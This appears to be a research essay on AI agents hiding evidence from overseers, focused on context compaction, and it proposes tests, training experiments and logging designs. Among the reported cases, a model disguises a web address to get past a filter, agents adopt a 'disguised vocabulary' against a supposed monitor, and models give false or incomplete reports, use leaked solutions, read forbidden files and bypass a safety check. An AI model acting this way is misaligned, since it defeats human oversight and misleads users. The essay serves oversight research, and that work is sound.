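The evidence has several weaknesses. The prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the model's representation of being graded is unsurprising. A second method, which looked for features, found one linked to knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, though Anthropic suspects the method was too limited to find one. Anthropic did not test whether the internal signal affected what the model did.

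A case from Mythos 5 shows a wider gap between what the model wrote and its internal activity. The model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and the software blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address in its next command. The verbaliser described the disguise as a deliberate trick to get past the filter.

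Models don't write down everything they compute, so unwritten reasoning is not always concealment. But Mythos 5 agents did try to disguise their reasoning in one incident, the only one of its kind that Anthropic observed. Anthropic's software had accidentally started several agents in the same workspace, and they began shutting down one another's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The attempt was obvious to anyone who read the text, but it shows that a model can try to hide its reasoning without any training against a real monitor.

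### How often it happened

Anthropic's published rates vary enormously because they count different things:

| What Anthropic counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cover-ups in internal coding sessions | Early versions of Mythos Preview | Fewer than 1 in a million sessions |
| The same | Final Mythos Preview | None found |
| Self-deleting workarounds | Mythos 5 | Below 0.001% of responses, none hidden from the user |
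| Working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user wanted | Fable 5.1 | Below 0.01% of responses |
| Final report contradicts what the model did, in training | Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% of runs |
| Using a leaked solution without saying so, in a dedicated test | Mythos 5.1 | 70.1% |

The first five figures are shares of all the work in which such behaviour might have occurred, most of which gave the model nothing to hide. The last comes from a test built to create the opportunity. The rate that a monitoring system records can be written as

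recorded rate = o × h × d

where o is how often the model has something to hide, h is how often it then hides it, and d is how often the monitoring notices. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 gives the model something to hide, it hides it 1 time in 100, and the monitoring catches 1 case in 10. The recorded rate would be one in a million, even though the true rate was ten times higher. Successful concealment lowers d, so these rates are best read as minimums. Anthropic also warns that cover-ups may be more common in settings where the possibility is more obvious to the model.

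Anthropic found no cases in the final Mythos Preview, but this is also hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions it checked. If cover-ups happened once in a million sessions and monitoring caught all of them, Anthropic would need to check about three million sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The clearest trend is a decline in false reports during training. On a shared set of training tasks, the final report contradicted what the model had done in 0.59 per cent of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent for more recent models. Anthropic used the same judge model for every measurement, but designed the check to flag only clear contradictions. It could therefore miss a report like the one about the five tests, which was accurate but incomplete.

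Omissions have not fallen as steadily. In another test, Anthropic asked models to summarize records of coding work that contained failures, choosing records in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so much less often, although Mythos 5 left them out slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Opus 5, released after those two models, did worse than Mythos 5.1 on the test with leaked solutions. The rate of cover-ups in internal use is harder to track over time because Anthropic sorted the incidents into different categories for each model.

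### Serious actions that nobody hid

An overseer can also discover an action late even when the agent did not try to hide it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

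The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search for such cases. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents. Even so, Anthropic's behavioural tests had not caught the incidents.

An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials the model had read files outside its permitted area. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Neither model had tried to hide it, and the evidence had been in the log all along. Similarly, if an auditor finds the unapproved payment of invoice 17 only months later, the delay alone is not evidence that the accounts agent concealed it.

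### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that training taught the models to please graders. The false line about macros fits this well, since only a checker would have any use for it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the kind of test that the earlier card lacked. In training tasks with graders that the model could exploit, researchers weakened its internal representation of being graded. This made the model boast less about its own conduct and claim less often that it had followed instructions, and it also lowered the model's reward.

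The effects were mostly on style, though, and the researchers saw no large change in more serious behaviour. They also studied a somewhat different version of Mythos 5. Awareness of graders was much lower in records of real internal use, which is where the two Mythos Preview cover-ups occurred, so a habit learned from graders could explain them only if it carried over to ungraded work.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the later stages of training are not the source of concealment. Anthropic took records of misbehaviour by Mythos Preview, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had two versions of the model continue from there. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also completed the later training. The later training increased cheating on tasks but modestly reduced deception and concealment. The result is uncertain because the fully trained version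 had written the start of each record, which might already have pushed the text-prediction version towards misbehaving.

Careless reporting is a second explanation, and probably accounts for many of the omissions. The models readily admitted what they had done when asked, which is easier to explain if they had just failed to mention it than if they were hiding it. Even an invented approval may be an honest mistake. In some records from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the model took a major action that the user hadn't requested, while its internal activity represented the user as having approved it.

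But carelessness doesn't explain why calling the use of leaked data "cheating" made models less likely to mention it, since the label should have no effect on a model that merely forgets to mention it. Carelessness also doesn't fit another record from the same early version, in which the model told a user that one strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its trial runs. The model couldn't run the game, and the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that it was making the trials up.

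The third explanation is deliberate deception. The strongest evidence is the widened margin of error, because the model wrote that it was trying to avoid looking suspicious. The internal evidence also suggests deception, but Anthropic cautions that verbalisers can invent details and that their descriptions alone don't establish what a model acted on.

Any deception in these cases was also limited in scope. Anthropic believes the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and its monitoring found no sign of long-term plans to deceive or evade oversight. A separate set of Anthropic case studies covers models that acted against their users' instructions for their own reasons, such as protecting another model. The cases include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

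### No known case of concealment by forgetting

None of these cases involved a trained memory gate that controlled forgetting. The models hid things from their users, but the leaked answer, the deleted test and the false quotation remained in records that Anthropic could read.

Where memory did play a part, the models kept evidence of what they had done, and they had a practical reason to keep it. Mythos 5 left itself a note about its self-deleting workaround so that a later session could remove the workaround if it was no longer needed. A near-final version of Fable 5.1 found a way to keep working when a safety check was out of service, and saved the method as reusable instructions.

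## How could concealment by forgetting be tested for?

An agent with limited memory drops most of what it reads, so a missing item is not in itself evidence of concealment.

A convincing test would have to show that the agent drops evidence more often than neutral details that are equally useful to it, and that this gap depends on what the monitor reads. If the monitor reads the full log, dropping evidence from memory doesn't help the agent hide it, so concealment should shrink while ordinary forgetting should stay the same.

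### A test with matched pairs

Suppose the accounts agent has paid 25 of its 40 invoices and is about to compact its context. Researchers have deliberately left two fields on invoice 17 empty, the approval field, which breaks a company rule, and the delivery-note field, which doesn't. The agent needs neither fact to pay the remaining invoices. After compaction, the researchers check which of these facts are still in the agent's memory.

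They repeat this with many pairs under two conditions. In one, the agent's instructions state that a reviewer will read only its memory. In the other, they state that the reviewer will read the full log. If the agent keeps a share e of the evidence and a share n of the neutral details, then

excess gap = (n − e, monitor reads only the memory) − (n − e, monitor reads the full log)

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

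| What the monitor reads | Evidence kept | Neutral details kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's memory | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| The full log | 68% | 70% | 2 points |

The excess gap is 28 points. The agent keeps 70 per cent of the neutral details in both conditions, so it isn't just writing shorter notes for one kind of reader. With 200 items in each of the four cells, the standard error is

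√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] ≈ 0.066

or about 6.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 41 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A smaller effect would need far more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an excess gap of 10 points, the researchers would need roughly 700 items per cell.

This calculation treats every item as independent, which is optimistic when several items come from the same run. If each run supplied ten pairs, and the within-pair differences from the same run had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the variance would be 1.9 times as large and the standard error would be about 9.1 points.

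Similar tasks cause the same problem on a larger scale. On the tasks that Chu used to develop the study of invented rules, the agent asked for confirmation in 98 per cent of runs with an invented restriction, and in 59 per cent when neutral filler replaced it. On new tasks, the share fell only from 85 to 80 per cent, which could easily be chance. Of the 64 restrictions in the development set, 61 came from only three task templates. A test for concealment would need many different tasks and an analysis plan that researchers fix before seeing the results.

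The excess gap can also be negative, because an honest agent that expects a reviewer to see only its memory has good reason to put more evidence there.

### Choosing the pairs

A badly chosen pair can produce a large gap even in an agent that isn't hiding anything. In the real coding sessions examined in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, compaction lost instructions on how to work far more often than feature requirements. The difference was as large as the 30-point gap in the invented example.

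Researchers could avoid this by swapping the rule. In half of the runs, the company would require approvals and treat delivery notes as optional, and in the other half it would do the reverse. Each sentence would then be evidence in half of the runs and a neutral detail in the rest, so differences in wording would cancel out. To check that the two facts are equally useful, researchers could delete each one from copies of the session and see whether the agent's later work suffers.

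*IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses a similar comparison to study withheld information. It gives a model the same clinical problem, framed as coming from either a doctor or a patient. In one example, a model explains to the doctor how to reduce a drug dose gradually but refuses to tell the patient. The answer to the doctor shows that the model didn't refuse out of ignorance. When the right action conflicted with the models' safety habits, they recommended it 13.1 percentage points less often to patients than to doctors.

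Several other differences could be mistaken for concealment, or could hide it:

- Length matters because long items use more memory, so an agent short of space may drop them first. The two facts should have nearly the same number of words.
- Position matters because many systems drop the oldest material first. The two facts should appear next to each other, in random order.
- Emotional wording, such as "unauthorised payment", may make an item stand out. An agent might then keep it more often than a dull detail, which would mask a real tendency to drop evidence. "Approval field: empty" is a better choice.
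- Awareness of being tested may make an agent behave unusually well. A sentence about who will read its memory is itself a clue, so it should look like a routine instruction and differ between the conditions by only a few words.

Awareness is the hardest of these to control. Researchers could put the information about the monitor into training documents instead of the prompt, as Højmark and colleagues did with information about the grader, but every condition would then need further training.

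The violation should also look natural. Researchers could let an agent work until it breaks a rule, save the session just before compaction, and run many copies from that point, much as Chu did. They would need many copies because the same starting point doesn't always give the same result. When Chu reran 52 unedited summaries with the same random seeds, only 37 led to the same number of runs with a confirmation request as before. Writing a violation into the history by hand would be quicker, but *Wait...what was I doing?* cites evidence that some models can distinguish their own earlier text from text someone else inserted.

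### Deciding whether an item is still there

Language models are poor at noticing omissions unless they know what to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes. Three changes to the judging procedure together raised the score only from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.634. In a separate comparison, explicitly telling a judge to report omissions raised the share it caught from 13 to 26 per cent, while it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of its readings of clean notes.

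Planted facts make omissions much easier to check for. A checker can ask whether the memory states that invoice 17 had no approval, instead of asking whether anything important is missing. *IatroBench* also illustrates the value of a specific checklist. Its main AI judge found no harm from omissions in 87 per cent of the cases where a structured evaluation found some.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a way to detect omissions without asking a judge. It compares the probability a language model assigns to a summary given the source with the probability it assigns given a copy in which one fact has been changed. The change should lower the probability if the summary includes that fact, and make little difference if the summary omits it. Rewording a source can also affect the probability, so one version of the method subtracts the effect of harmless paraphrases. By design, the method doesn't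 determine whether the summary should have included the fact. In a test for concealment, the neutral member of each pair provides the standard of comparison.

Researchers must also decide what counts as the agent's memory. *MemAudit* (2026) compares everything in an agent's long-term store with what the agent's normal search returns, and finds that the search often never returns stored evidence. The agent can't retrieve such a fact, but an auditor who can read the whole archive still can. The test should record both what the archive contains and what the agent's search returns.

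A check that looks only for a plain statement of an item would miss a disguised one. Corruption checks and the steganographic gap could help find information hidden in the wording of a summary. Comparing the agent with a twin that never saw the item, or using a probe, could show whether a dropped item still has any influence.

### Why the task must depend on early information

Many current benchmarks would be a poor setting for this test because agents can recover most of what compaction removes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding software and training small language models. The goal never changed, and the agents' work stayed on disk, where they could read it again. Researchers varied the amount of text that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the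 lowest setting and two or fewer at the highest. Yet scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with large context windows.

Results are much worse when a task depends on details spread throughout the text. The same paper cites a GPT-5 agent using compaction that scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

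If the accounts agent can reopen invoice 17 at any time, dropping the approval field from its memory doesn't hurt its performance and removes little information from its reach. The test would work better if the invoice system closed each record after payment, or if the manager stated some approvals only once, in a message that compaction would replace. Some tasks should later require the planted facts and others should not. An agent that drops evidence it will need later gives up task reward, which suggests that some other pressure favors forgetting.

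The agent also needs to retain a moderate share of ordinary details. In the software task, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules against cheating, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that forgets nine rules out of ten can't forget evidence much more often than it forgets neutral details. Researchers could adjust the memory limit for each model until it keeps about 70 per cent of the neutral items.

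### The missing training experiment

Researchers could run the matched-pair test on an existing agent, but the test would not show how that agent learned to drop evidence. An agent that learned a fixed habit in training might also drop evidence under both conditions. If the gap were 30 points in each condition, the excess gap would be zero. Finding the cause requires training several versions of the same agent.

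The obvious experiment is to build a model organism with a learned memory gate. A gate that deletes blocks of text, like the one in *Memory as Action*, would be convenient because every deletion appears in the full log. Researchers would train three copies of one starting model on the same invoices, with the same memory limit and the same reward for payments. The first copy would have no monitor. The second would lose reward whenever a monitor reading its memory flagged a violation. The third would lose the same amount whenever a monitor reading the full log flagged one.

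Training would have to reward violations, for instance by giving credit for payments made without approval. According to the incentive model, the copy with the memory monitor would then gain the most from hidden violations. After training, all three copies would take the matched-pair test from the same saved sessions, under both descriptions of the monitor.

| Result after training | What it would support |
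|---|---|
| Only the copy trained with the memory monitor drops extra evidence, however the prompt describes the monitor | Penalties from that monitor taught a fixed habit of omission |
| That copy drops extra evidence mainly when the prompt describes a memory-only monitor | The agent learned to adapt to what its monitor can see |
| Both monitored copies drop extra evidence, and the unmonitored copy doesn't | Penalties taught the agent to avoid recording violations, even where this gained it nothing |
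| All three copies drop extra evidence to a similar degree | The task reward or memory limit caused the omissions without a monitor |
| The memory-monitored copy no longer states the evidence but still acts on it | The agent learned to disguise evidence |
| Both monitored copies break the rule less often and show no extra loss of evidence | Penalties taught the agent to comply |

A fourth copy, rewarded directly for dropping evidence, would be deliberately trained to conceal. The test should easily detect this, so the copy would also serve as a positive control. If the matched-pair test missed it, a result of zero for the other copies would mean very little. Chu used a similar control, planting a false approval in agents' summaries. Replacing the approval with neutral filler cut the runs in which the agent took the forbidden action from 53 to 1 out of 142, so Chu's method could clearly detect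 a strong effect.

The researchers would need to repeat each kind of training several times. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models of different sizes, each trained only once, and suggests that chance variation between runs might explain why one didn't fit the trend. The researchers should also test the copies throughout training, because the change could be as sudden as the one Schulz and colleagues saw in hidden reasoning.

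### Adapting OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

The same publication introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, of how much a monitor can learn from an agent's reasoning. They come in three kinds:

- An *intervention* evaluation changes something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can detect why the agent's behaviour changed.
- A *process* evaluation uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps that the agent took.
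- An *outcome-property* evaluation tests whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

The main metric multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property the monitor is meant to detect that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

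Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because an agent given a hint might have chosen the suggested answer anyway. *OwlSight* (2026) uses the excess fraction, s = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are now the rates of suggested answers with and without the hint. If the monitor flags a share f of the suggested answers in runs with the hint, the adjusted true positive rate is f/s, capped at 1. Suppose the hint raises the rate of suggested answers from 20 to 60 per cent, so s is about 0.67. A monitor that flags half of the suggested answers in runs with the hint then has an adjusted rate of 0.75, and with a true negative rate of 0.9 it scores about 0.68. The adjusted rate measures only whether the monitor flags enough runs, since nobody knows which individual answers the hint changed.

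OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Monitorability didn't fall noticeably during two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, though two runs can't rule out a decline at a larger scale. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. Scores were very low on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

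Good results on one test of reasoning wouldn't necessarily carry over to another, let alone to tests of memory. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of these evaluations on 12 models and found that the relationship between a model's control over its reasoning and its monitorability depended on the kind of control and the kind of evaluation.

An intervention evaluation for memory could leave the approval field empty in half of the runs and fill it in for the other half. The monitor would then have to tell from the memory alone whether the approval was missing. But the existing scoring rule would often exclude this test. *OwlSight* counts only interventions that change the agent's behaviour, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) requires a change in at least 5 per cent of cases. An agent that pays with or without the approval doesn't change its behaviour, so a memory test would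 have to score whether the monitor can recover the fact itself. If the agent's memory keeps a record of 40 per cent of the missing approvals and the monitor never raises a false alarm, the score is 0.40, compared with 0.70 for the matching delivery notes.

A process evaluation could use company rules under which an invoice needs either a manager's signature or a matching purchase order. The monitor would have to work out from the agent's memory which one the agent checked for each invoice, and evaluators would compare its answers with the full log.

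In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor would predict whether the agent had paid any invoice without approval. The drop in its score when it reads the agent's memory instead of the full log would measure how much oversight is lost. Ordinary forgetting also lowers the score, so the researchers would need to make the same comparison for missing delivery notes.

OpenAI also found that follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" made models easier to monitor, though the gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its new reasoning. In those tests, the model could still see its original reasoning, but after compaction the accounts agent may no longer have the information to report. Researchers could ask one copy of the agent the question just before compaction and another copy just after. If the first copy reports the missing approval and the second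 doesn't, the fact was lost in between. Using copies also prevents the question from influencing what the original agent writes.

### Records that make omissions easier to find

All of these tests require a full log that the agent cannot edit. Researchers could use UK AISI's Inspect software, which supports several forms of compaction, instead of building a new record-keeping system.

A full log can also reduce the incentive to drop evidence, if the monitor reads it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session. OpenAI introduced it after a long-running model took a series of steps that looked acceptable individually but added up to something unacceptable. It then replayed a small set of past misconduct cases with its new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably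 more of the misconduct than the earlier ones had, and the cases they missed were minor. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection rate and tested the monitor together with other changes. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

If the agent moves old material to a recoverable archive instead of deleting it, as in VISTA, an auditor can see both what left the working context and whether the agent ever retrieved it. The benefit to the agent is less certain. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not improve any of the scores on reproducing research, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

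Developers can also give the agent a notice listing what compaction removed. *Wait...what was I doing?*, a case study from November 2026, tested such notices. A coding agent had found a way to fix a problem with copying text from a terminal, but compaction removed the reasoning in which it chose that approach. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

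The researchers saved the session just before that compaction and continued it many times with different methods. The agent kept to its original approach in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 runs with an ordinary summary, and in 24 of 35 runs with a method that kept the agent's earlier visible text word for word, stated which kinds of content were missing, and offered a tool for searching the full history.

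When the researchers removed the notices but kept the text and the search tool, the figure fell to 20 of 35. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the test could have detected only a large effect. The notices did seem to change what the agent looked for, since 8 of its 37 searches with them concerned earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of 37 without them. The study covers only one moment in one session, so other tasks might give different results.

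A deletion notice shows an overseer where to look in the full log, so it is useful even if it doesn't help the agent. The software should generate the notice, because an agent that conceals evidence could omit the deletion from a notice it wrote itself. A detailed notice such as "approval field of invoice 17 removed" would put the evidence back into the working context. For the matched-pair test, notices should therefore list only the kind of material removed and its place in the log, in the same form for evidence and neutral details.

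### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, proposes rules for *episodic memory*, an agent's record of particular events that it took part in. DeChant's four principles are that:

1. users should be able to interpret the memories;
2. users should be able to add or delete memories;
3. the format should let users isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system;
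4. agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

Under the first principle, an auditor could read the accounts agent's memory. The second and third would let researchers remove one fact and observe the effect, as the matched-pair test requires. The fourth addresses concealment most directly. DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory might find it easier to change the memory than to improve its work.

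A learned memory gate breaks the fourth principle because it is meant to let the agent decide what to drop. Developers could resolve this by keeping both a working context that the agent can edit and a full log that it can't. DeChant also sees a tension between letting users delete memories and keeping them intact. If a manager asks the company to erase the record of invoice 17, the log should at least show who deleted it and when, or an auditor might blame the agent.

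Better memory doesn't always make an agent safer. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for reasoning. An agent with a long memory might also learn when audits happen and what they cover. These are reasons to restrict the agent's access to the full log, including read access. DeChant argues that an agent's history is unusually easy to withhold from the agent because, unlike general knowledge, it isn't on the internet.

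### What complete records cost

A complete log is a privacy risk because it keeps everything the agent saw. The accounts agent's log would contain bank details and private messages from suppliers, most of which have nothing to do with any violation. DeChant warns that people could use a household robot's memories to spy on one another, and that companies and governments might want access too. Deleting logs sooner would limit the harm but also limit how far back an investigation could go. Encrypting the log and restricting access would partly solve the problem if an independent auditor held the key.

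Storage is a smaller problem for text. At about four bytes per token, 8 million tokens take roughly 32 megabytes. Hidden states are much larger. A layer with 4,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, takes 8,000 bytes per token, about 2,000 times as much as the text. A company that wanted to use probes later would probably save hidden states only at certain points, such as just before each compaction. DeChant notes that raw video would also be too large and slow to search for most purposes.

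Reading the log may be harder than storing it. *MemoSync* (2026) studied software developers who used coding agents with long-term memory. Those who could inspect and edit the full memory file monitored it less accurately than any other group. The study recommends that agents help people find the memories relevant to the current task. That could work well for ordinary mistakes, but it would let an agent with something to hide influence what its overseer reads. The study also raises the problem of bias in the agent's selection.

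An overseer could instead have independent software choose which parts of the log to check, some of them at random. Random checks leave most runs unread, so they deter violations only if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier invented example, breaking the rule gained the agent 0.3. If auditors checked 5 per cent of runs at random and caught every violation in them, with no false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 0.3/0.05, or 6, to make compliance the better choice.
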